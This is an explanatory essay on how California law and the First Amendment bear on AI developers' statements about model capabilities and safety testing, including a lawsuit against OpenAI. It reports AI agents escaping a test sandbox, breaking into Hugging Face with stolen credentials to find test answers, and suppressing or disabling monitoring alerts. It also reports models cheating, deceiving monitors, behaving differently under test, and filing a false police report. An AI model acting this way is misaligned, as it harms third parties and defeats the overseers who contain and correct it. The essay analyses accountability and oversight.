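Enforceable promises can also tempt a developer to understate what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could have forced a very costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had given in. SB 53 adds to that pressure by penalizing companies that break their promises, and its ban on false statements is the main deterrent to understating capabilities.

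### Do these laws require consistency?

SB 53 and RAISE require each statement a developer makes about dangerous capabilities to be true and not misleading, but neither requires the developer to compare what it tells different audiences or explain the differences. OpenAI may keep two frameworks with different categories, and may rate a model "critical" under one without giving the equivalent rating under the other, as long as it publishes the summaries that SB 53 requires.

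In practice, the ban still discourages some inconsistency. If a developer makes two contradictory statements about catastrophic risk, at least one is false, and the attorney general can act on it no matter who heard it. The attorney general can also check the developer's other statements against its published frameworks and system cards.

An episode at Google shows how this could work. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On February 12, 2026, it released an updated version of its Deep Think reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

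A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. This suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. The inference could be wrong, because better use of an old model can also raise a score a great deal. If Gallagher is right, the spokesperson's first answer was false. It could have violated SB 53 if it was material and the good-faith exception did not apply, even though Google gave it to a small nonprofit rather than a regulator.

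The laws do much less about true statements about different models. A developer could tell the Office of Emergency Services in confidence that a model it uses internally might escape its control, and tell the public that the model it sells poses no such risk. Both statements could be true, and SB 53 would not require the developer to publish the internal assessment. Given what Axios reported about the power of unreleased models, the public and confidential accounts probably differ most in cases like this.

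## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety statements

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public about how carefully it tests its models. SB 53 had been in force for more than ten months, but Bonta relied on two older laws, the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law. The case is the first large test of how deception law applies to what a developer says about its own testing. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

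Other plaintiffs had already accused OpenAI of deceiving people about safety. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Florida was suing the company for falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Eight more states sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix noted in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that their complaints shared large identical passages. Those suits mainly concern ChatGPT's effects on its users. Four days before Bonta filed, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites the same attack that prompted California's suit, but California can also draw on its own investigation.

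### The attack and the subpoena

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of experimental models in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

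In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that when OpenAI experiments, it deliberately leaves out or removes the safeguards its public models have. This is not necessarily wrong, because a developer can't find out how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. But containment then depends entirely on the sandbox and the monitoring. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

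OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI presumably meant its own customers, so both statements can be true. Someone who read only OpenAI's statement would still have underestimated the damage.

Bonta announced an investigation in September. According to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, on September 30. He alleges that the company sent back public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) found such stonewalling hard to reconcile with the company's public statements about transparency. That criticism is fair if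 the allegation is true. But Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena, a short time for a large company to collect and review its records, and OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported. This is the closest the case comes to showing that OpenAI told a regulator one thing and the public another, but the numbers alone do not prove deception. OpenAI may have published its figure before it finished counting, or may have used a narrower definition of losing control. If it knew of more than 80 incidents and presented the 27 as a complete list, the public figure was false. If it presented them as examples, a court would have to decide whether readers took them to be most of the incidents.

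OpenAI would have difficulty disputing the larger number, since the state can use the company's own statement as evidence against it. OpenAI could still explain what it had counted.

### What OpenAI had promised

Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured its users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development. He also accuses OpenAI of lacking the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The last column below gives answers that OpenAI might offer, not ones it has made in court.

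| Assurance, as Bonta describes it | What he sets against it | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tests models in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from breaking out and causing damage | Hundreds of agents broke out and attacked another company | "Secure" never meant that escape was impossible |
| It tests under strict control and constant oversight | It missed earlier escapes and heard about the attack from the victim | The monitoring was running but failed to catch the agents |
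| It puts appropriate safeguards in place throughout development | It broke its own internal policies, including the one on continuous monitoring | The policies left room for judgment about what monitoring to use |

Much depends on OpenAI's exact words. A court might dismiss a bare reference to "robust" safeguards as puffery, but "constant oversight" is easier to check. A monitor can run constantly and still miss things, but most readers would take the phrase to mean that somebody would notice hundreds of agents attacking another company for more than two days.

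Readers of OpenAI's assurances might also assume that people did the monitoring. Johnson (2026) noted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on written instructions to restrain them. If OpenAI did the same without making that clear, its assurances may have left a false impression even though its monitors never stopped running.

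Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures after the attack. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta cites both, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Neither disclosure shows that an assurance from the spring was false when OpenAI gave it, unless the same weakness already existed then.

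OpenAI responded that the state seemed to be singling it out for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company also pointed out that since July it had published a technical report and a separate independent report, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for disclosing cases in which models act against its intentions.

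The nonprofits' complaint partly supports OpenAI on the facts, because it also describes incidents involving Anthropic's models, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. But other developers' incidents do not make OpenAI's assurances true. If the whole industry knew that models escape from tests, OpenAI had more reason to qualify its assurances.

### What the state must prove

Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Each is a separate basis for a claim, and according to Vinyas, Bonta uses all three.

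To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public. As under the Federal Trade Commission's test, it need not prove that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, that anyone relied on the statements, or that anyone lost money as a result. But since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under the same law have had to show that they lost money or property themselves, which the four nonprofits may struggle to do.

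OpenAI could object that people choose ChatGPT for what it does, not for how the company runs its laboratory. But in 2002, California's supreme court let an activist sue Nike under section 17200 over press releases and letters defending the conditions in its suppliers' factories. Like OpenAI's statements, Nike's were about how the company made its products. Nike's critics, though, could point to shoppers who refuse to buy from sweatshops. It would help Bonta to find customers, perhaps hospitals or banks, that cared how OpenAI contained its experiments before they trusted it with their data.

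Vinyas reports that Bonta also counts the agents' own behavior as deception by OpenAI, because the agents got into other organizations' systems by impersonation and with stolen or falsified credentials. This argument is bolder than the one about public assurances, since a company normally deceives people through its employees or advertising, and these agents were acting against OpenAI's wishes. Even if a judge rejected this argument, the claim about OpenAI's own statements could go ahead.

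The other two parts of section 17200 do not depend on what OpenAI told anyone. Bonta argues that it was unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. California courts have often judged unfairness by weighing the harm a practice does against the business's reasons for it. Bonta also argues that the same conduct was unlawful because it created a public nuisance.

A public nuisance is an interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that the interference was substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI caused it. OpenAI can argue that its agents attacked particular organizations rather than the public, and that it has since isolated its tests more thoroughly and restricted their internet access. Bonta answers that the agents also attacked foreign governments' health databases and widely used stores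 of computer code, and that any connected computer could be attacked next.

California could therefore win without persuading the court that any safety statement was misleading. A victory or settlement would do little to clarify how deception law treats such statements, unless the judge ruled separately on the deception claim.

### The absence of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites section 17200 and the nuisance statute, and press accounts describe only those claims. SB 53 does not appear to be a legal basis for the suit, although the word "unlawful" in section 17200 would normally let the state base a claim on a violation of another law.

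KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack. That would explain why the lawsuit has no claim over failing to report, but not why it leaves out the law's separate ban on false statements.

The choice means Bonta doesn't have to prove a connection between OpenAI's assurances and catastrophic risk. OpenAI also can't rely on SB 53's good-faith exception, so its staff's sincere belief that the sandbox would hold is not a complete defense.

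### What the state could win

The maximum penalty under section 17200 is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. California has sued both OpenAI Group, the operating company, and the OpenAI Foundation. The state would need to prove 400 violations by one of them to reach the $1 million that SB 53 allows for a single violation.

Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation, which can make the total penalty large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under section 17200 and the state's false advertising law. OpenAI's assurances may have reached a very large audience, but the state would have to persuade the judge to count readers or copies instead of a handful of blog posts.

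Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it improperly obtained and to give up profits from the practices he challenges. Both amounts would be hard to calculate. Customers paid for a useful product, and it is unclear how much of the price they paid because they believed the sandboxes were secure. Hugging Face's cleanup costs probably do not qualify for restitution, since OpenAI never received that money.

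Court orders could matter more than money. If the judge only prohibited misleading statements, OpenAI could comply by making more modest promises, but if the judge ordered it to abate a nuisance, it would have to change how it contains and monitors its models. The suit also gives the state a second way to get the records it wanted in September, because each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other.

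### When a developer has warned of the danger

Bonta disputes OpenAI's claims about its safeguards, but he accepts its claims about what its models can do and does not accuse it of hiding their capabilities. He describes the models as able to find new vulnerabilities and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and says that "OpenAI is well aware" of how unpredictably they behave. He cites the company's warnings about AI-powered attacks, which go back nearly a decade, as evidence that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

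The division is not exact. In a passage that Boone quotes, Bonta answers OpenAI's safety promises with complaints about the models themselves, which he says "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. If OpenAI had told customers that its models reliably follow instructions, it would have made a capability claim that the state could attack as an overstatement.

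Foreseeability matters most to the nuisance claim. In 2017, a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. OpenAI's published warnings would make it very hard for the company to claim it did not know what its models might do if they escaped.

This does not mean that a developer becomes liable by admitting danger. In September, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* discussed whether executives' talk of existential threats would let anyone sue before a disaster, and reported that lawyers were doubtful. California sued after an attack. OpenAI is exposed to a deception claim mainly because it added a reassurance to its warnings. When a company says its model can break into networks, people have good reason to care whether its next sentence, about how safely it tests that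 model, is true.

Keeping quiet would have given OpenAI limited protection, because the state could have used the company's internal test results to show what OpenAI knew. Publicly denying that the models were dangerous would also have been a false statement.

If OpenAI had instead announced that its sandboxes sometimes failed and its monitors missed things, it would have had a good defense to the claim that it deceived the public. The announcement would have been a poor defense to the claims of unfairness and nuisance, and might have strengthened them by showing that OpenAI knew the tests were unsafe and continued anyway. Under securities law, by contrast, Anthropic's frightening warnings to investors help protect it from its shareholders. But if one of its models caused similar damage, an attorney general could quote the same warnings to show that the company foresaw it.

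California does not have to prove that OpenAI's models were capable of serious cyberattacks, because the company had said they were and the agents had carried one out. If a developer denied having such a model, and its model had not yet attacked anyone, the state would have to prove the capability, which would be difficult.

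## Proving that a developer understated a danger

To show that a developer understated a model's abilities, an accuser has to find out what the model could do at the time. Buyers can often do this with ordinary products. Anyone who subscribed to Workado's tool for detecting AI-written text could test it on their own documents and see it fail. But outsiders can seldom run an unreleased model. When they try a released one, its safeguards may block the request, and a blocked request doesn't show what the model could do without them. Outsiders usually have to rely on tests that the developer chose, ran and described.

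### How a true report can understate a danger

Those tests can make a model look safer than it is without anyone writing a false sentence. With weak elicitation, testers give the model few attempts or poor tools and accurately report that it failed. METR tried to guard against this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It used AI to search the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was failing on purpose, and it sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that the answers made it more confident that the capabilities it had measured were not misleading. A checklist commits a developer to specific answers in a way that a system card may not, but METR still relied on OpenAI to answer truthfully.

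A developer can also test one version of a model and make claims about another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of July 15. Readers could see the date, so Anthropic did not mislead them, but anyone who cites the report in December as evidence about Anthropic's current models is claiming more than the report supports.

Narrow questions have a similar effect. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that a model could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. METR accepted that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had also surveyed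 people who used the model and counted one missing answer as a negative one. This looks more like carelessness than deceit, though METR also thought the survey was too small to be much evidence about the overall risk.

Redaction can change the impression a document gives even if every remaining sentence is true. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, which METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low. It then added, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers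 more.

Anthropic's public sentence fairly summarized its best estimate, and the company's belief that the estimate erred on the high side counts in its favor. But the public version left out how unsure the company was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

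Developers also often write that they found "no evidence of" a dangerous ability. They can truthfully write this after a single careless test, but many readers take it to mean that the model lacks the ability.

### What 50 failures can prove

Suppose testers ask a model to carry out a cyberattack 50 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest success rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

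(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A model that succeeds almost 6% of the time would fail all 50 attempts in about one of every 20 such tests. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit on the success rate and is easier to remember. To lower that limit to 1%, testers would need 299 failures in a row, and for 0.1%, about 3,000.

Six percent is a high success rate if an attacker can try many times. With 50 attempts, the attacker would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. A model with a true rate of 1% would give the attacker the same chance after 300 attempts, and a 50-attempt test would miss the ability about 60% of the time.

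| Sentence in a system card | Do 50 failures support it? |
|---|---|
| "The model failed all 50 attempts under these conditions." | Yes |
| "At 95% confidence, it succeeds less than 6% of the time under these conditions." | Yes, if the attempts were independent |
| "We found no evidence that the model can do this." | It is literally true, but a half-truth if readers will take it to mean "cannot" |
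| "The model cannot do this." | No |
| "It could not do this even with better tools." | No, because nobody tested that |

A developer that wrote "cannot" on this evidence alone would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable, as California's good-faith exception requires.

The 6% limit assumes that the 50 attempts are independent. If the testers used five different tasks and tried each one ten times, the model may have been unable to do those particular five. In the worst case, the 50 attempts count as only five, and the limit rises to about 45%. The calculation also accounts only for chance. If a faulty tool made every attempt fail, running more attempts would not show whether the model could do the tasks.

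Readers can check this only if the developer publishes the number of attempts, the tasks and the tools. Developers often publish much less. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 AI agents, found that 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no public information about outside testing. Only four had a system card specific to the agent. The survey recorded whether developers disclosed results but not how well they described their test conditions, so it probably makes the few that published something look more transparent than they are.

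Similar reasoning applies when a company searches its records for incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering files for METR in August found a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The July list was therefore incomplete, although Anthropic seems to have missed the fourth case honestly and reported it once it knew.

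Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. The number of transcripts doesn't show how well the search recognizes an incident. A search that catches only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four known ones, so on their own the four successes show only that the search probably catches about half of incidents or more. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so a different kind of incident might be harder to spot.

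A company can also understate a danger by how it explains an incident. In these four cases, someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet while telling Claude it was in a simulation. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the incidents on this misconfiguration rather than on "misaligned goals". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces criticism by Nathan Calvin, who says the company later walked this back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the letter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached real systems, but not whether a safer model would have noticed and stopped.

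### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The August report also covered the risk of misalignment in high-stakes work. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Outsiders could not test the claim, because Anthropic used the most capable model in the report only internally and had never released it.

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

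METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because it trusted the company's alignment training or safeguards. That reassurance weakens as models become more capable. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The 50 failed attempts have the same weakness, since a reassuring result is little evidence of safety if the test would probably have come out the same way for a dangerous model.

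The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring, even though the conclusion about risk was the same in both versions.

This does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. A detailed account of how a monitor failed could help a person or a model evade it next time, so a company that redacts only for security will tend to remove its most embarrassing examples. It could avoid misleading readers by stating in general terms that the missing examples are less favorable than the rest. METR now does something like this in its reports by disclosing whether its conclusions depended on anything a company made it remove. In its *Frontier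 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions beyond those it noted.

The review is useful to a plaintiff or an attorney general mostly as a guide to what to ask for. It shows that a fuller version exists and on which subject it differs from the public one.

### Where the proof could come from

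The best proof is usually in the developer's own files. Test logs show how many attempts testers made, which tools they used and which results the developer left out of the system card. Drafts and messages can show that an executive knew about a bad result before giving a reassurance. The developer pays for these records and decides what goes into them. It may also ask its lawyers to direct a sensitive test and then claim that the results are privileged. An accuser normally needs a subpoena or a lawsuit to see any of these files.

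Employees can tell investigators where to look for evidence. California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The developer may not use a contract to prevent the report. If it retaliates, the employee can sue and, if they win, recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

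That protection doesn't cover a salesperson who discovers that a system card is false. California's general whistleblower law probably would, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, and SB 53 makes such a false statement a violation. Neither law protects an employee who goes straight to a newspaper.

SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays them between 10% and 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million, but only for information about a violation of securities law. An engineer who knows that a public company misled investors about a dangerous model therefore has a financial reason to report it. One who knows only that the company misled safety officials has legal protection but would be acting mainly out of conscience.

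Government testers are better placed than employees to measure a capability, because they can run their own experiments. Taxpayers fund them, but the developer normally supplies the model and may choose when to do so. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, and the institute published an account of the incident. A developer that had told customers its model would never do this would have struggled to explain the incident.

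In the United States, the equivalent body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. An administration could prefer a low danger rating if it wants American companies to win the AI race, or a high one if it is in a dispute with a particular company. The concern would matter less if the center published its test results, but results about hacking may well be classified.

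Outside auditors are the newest source of evidence. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the administration's AI accord in September and agreed in early December on dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026) listed the commitments in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

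The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for completing the audits. The companies hire the auditors, so they can pick ones they expect to be lenient. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to detailed legal standards, a regulator inspects them, and investors can sue them. AI auditors have no comparable rules yet.

Anthropic had already gone further on October 15, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team "employee-like" access. It wrote that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR has generally relied on donations and has declined payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free use of their models. Anthropic also named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies announced a partnership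 in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so Accenture has much more to lose than METR by offending Anthropic.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubted that even METR is independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR's reviews since then have been more critical than one would expect from a captive evaluator. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can withdraw access, and its offer will last only if it keeps tolerating the criticism.

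Anthropic also controls much of what METR can publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The stated reason is plausible, because details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to a rival, but METR wrote that readers had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

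Those redactions would not bind a court. A confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from a subpoena, so METR's staff could have to testify about what they saw. Developers know this, and some may show evaluators less as a result.

Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make standardized claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to asking an auditor whether a model is safe, but it applies much less to asking whether the company ran the tests it described, counted every result, and told the public the same thing as its own board. An auditor could check these things now, and doing so would catch many of the understatements described above.

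### The Volkswagen precedent

In the Volkswagen emissions case, outsiders exposed a false regulatory record by taking their own measurements. Engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable equipment that measured their exhaust, and published the results in 2014. The nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation funded the study. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed the official laboratory test.

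Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems, and it recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators retested the cars and found that the update made little difference. After federal and state officials refused to approve its 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software detected laboratory tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. In January 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

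AI models, like Volkswagen's cars, can behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may do so more often than the company believes. But a gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use would prove much less about what the developer knew than Volkswagen's software did. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software to cheat, so finding it was strong evidence of fraud, whereas an AI model might learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it.

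Dangerous capabilities also lack the unit of measurement and legal limit that emissions have. Volkswagen confessed only when regulators withheld an approval it needed, but American AI developers need no formal approval to release a model. Above all, the engineers in West Virginia could test cars already on the road without asking Volkswagen for anything. Brinsa notes that METR had access to Anthropic's records and researchers but neither requested nor received permission to test the unreleased models itself.

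## Free speech, federal preemption and the risk that developers say less

Outsiders could check many more of a developer's claims if the law required developers to publish their test records. But the First Amendment limits what a state can make a company say, as well as what a state can punish it for saying. Federal law could also override state rules altogether.

### Opinions, advocacy and sales talk

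The First Amendment protects political argument most strongly. A chief executive who tells a newspaper that licensing AI would be a mistake is giving a policy opinion, and no agency can fine him for being wrong. Advertising and other commercial speech get weaker protection, and misleading commercial speech gets none. The FTC could therefore act against DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" claims with little risk of violating the First Amendment.

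False statements outside commerce are harder to punish. Xavier Alvarez falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down the law he had been convicted under, and four justices refused to recognize a general First Amendment exception for false statements. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) lists the narrower categories that the government can still punish, including fraud, defamation, perjury and false statements to government officials.

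SB 53 could be open to a First Amendment challenge because its ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to commercial speech. California could easily defend a penalty for a lie in a sales presentation. If the same lie appeared in an opinion article opposing a safety bill, a court might decide it was not commercial speech and apply a much stricter test.

California's best answer comes from the suit over Nike's factories, in which the state's supreme court treated Nike's letters and press releases as commercial speech because the company was making factual statements about its own operations to potential customers. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case in 2003 without settling the question. OpenAI's assurances about its sandboxes fit the California definition fairly well, but a memo to legislators would not.

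### When a state can make a company speak

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains to legislators the three tests courts use for laws that compel a company to publish information.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most laws that dictate what someone says, unless the speech is commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Laws rarely survive. |
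| *Central Hudson*, or intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most laws survive. |

The choice of test often decides the case, and judges have become less willing to use *Zauderer*, the test that is easiest for the government to pass. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices California required at centers that counsel pregnant women against abortion, because abortion is controversial. Courts have since struck down required cancer warnings about glyphosate, a weedkiller, and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about whether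 AI could cause a catastrophe, so a developer could argue that a required statement on that subject is controversial too.

Judges have also narrowed what counts as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a state law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children and how they reduced them. It reasoned that the law required companies to "opine on" harmful content. SB 53 also requires companies to report on risks and precautions, so the ruling could be used against it. But the children's law led companies to judge other people's speech, while whether a model can break into a computer network is a question of fact.

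### xAI v. Bonta

The first big test for AI is a challenge to AB 2013, a California law on training data. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material and when the developer collected them. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law compelled it to speak, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation.

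On March 4, 2026, Jesus Bernal, a federal judge in Riverside, California, refused to block the state's AI training disclosure law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He treated the required summaries of training data as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone looking for medical answers, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI said the law was really meant to influence its models' political views, but Bernal found that the language about bias came from a supporter of the bill, not the law itself.

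The judge was tempted to use the lenient *Zauderer* test but applied *Central Hudson*, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* except to correct misleading advertising. Under *Central Hudson*, he found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he thought later evidence might show that they were of little use or that California had demanded too much. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, so the ruling is a much weaker endorsement of the law than the result suggests.

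xAI's other arguments failed partly because the company had been so general. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's complaint about its "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company had not identified a trade secret precisely enough for him to find that the state was taking one. It also objected that the law did not define "dataset", but Bernal noticed that xAI had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

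xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. xAI contends that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions, but according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28. The law remains in force, and Bernal has paused his own proceedings until the appeal is over.

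The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends speakers against the government, supports California. Its brief, described in its article *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. That position makes sense if commercial speech is protected in order to inform buyers, as Bernal also suggested.

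### Facts, forecasts and the climate ruling

Nine days before the xAI argument, a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws. Its decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, may matter more to SB 53 than the xAI case will. The panel let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found two other requirements likely unconstitutional, one to report the emissions of suppliers, customers and other third parties, and one to publish reports on the financial risks companies face from climate change.

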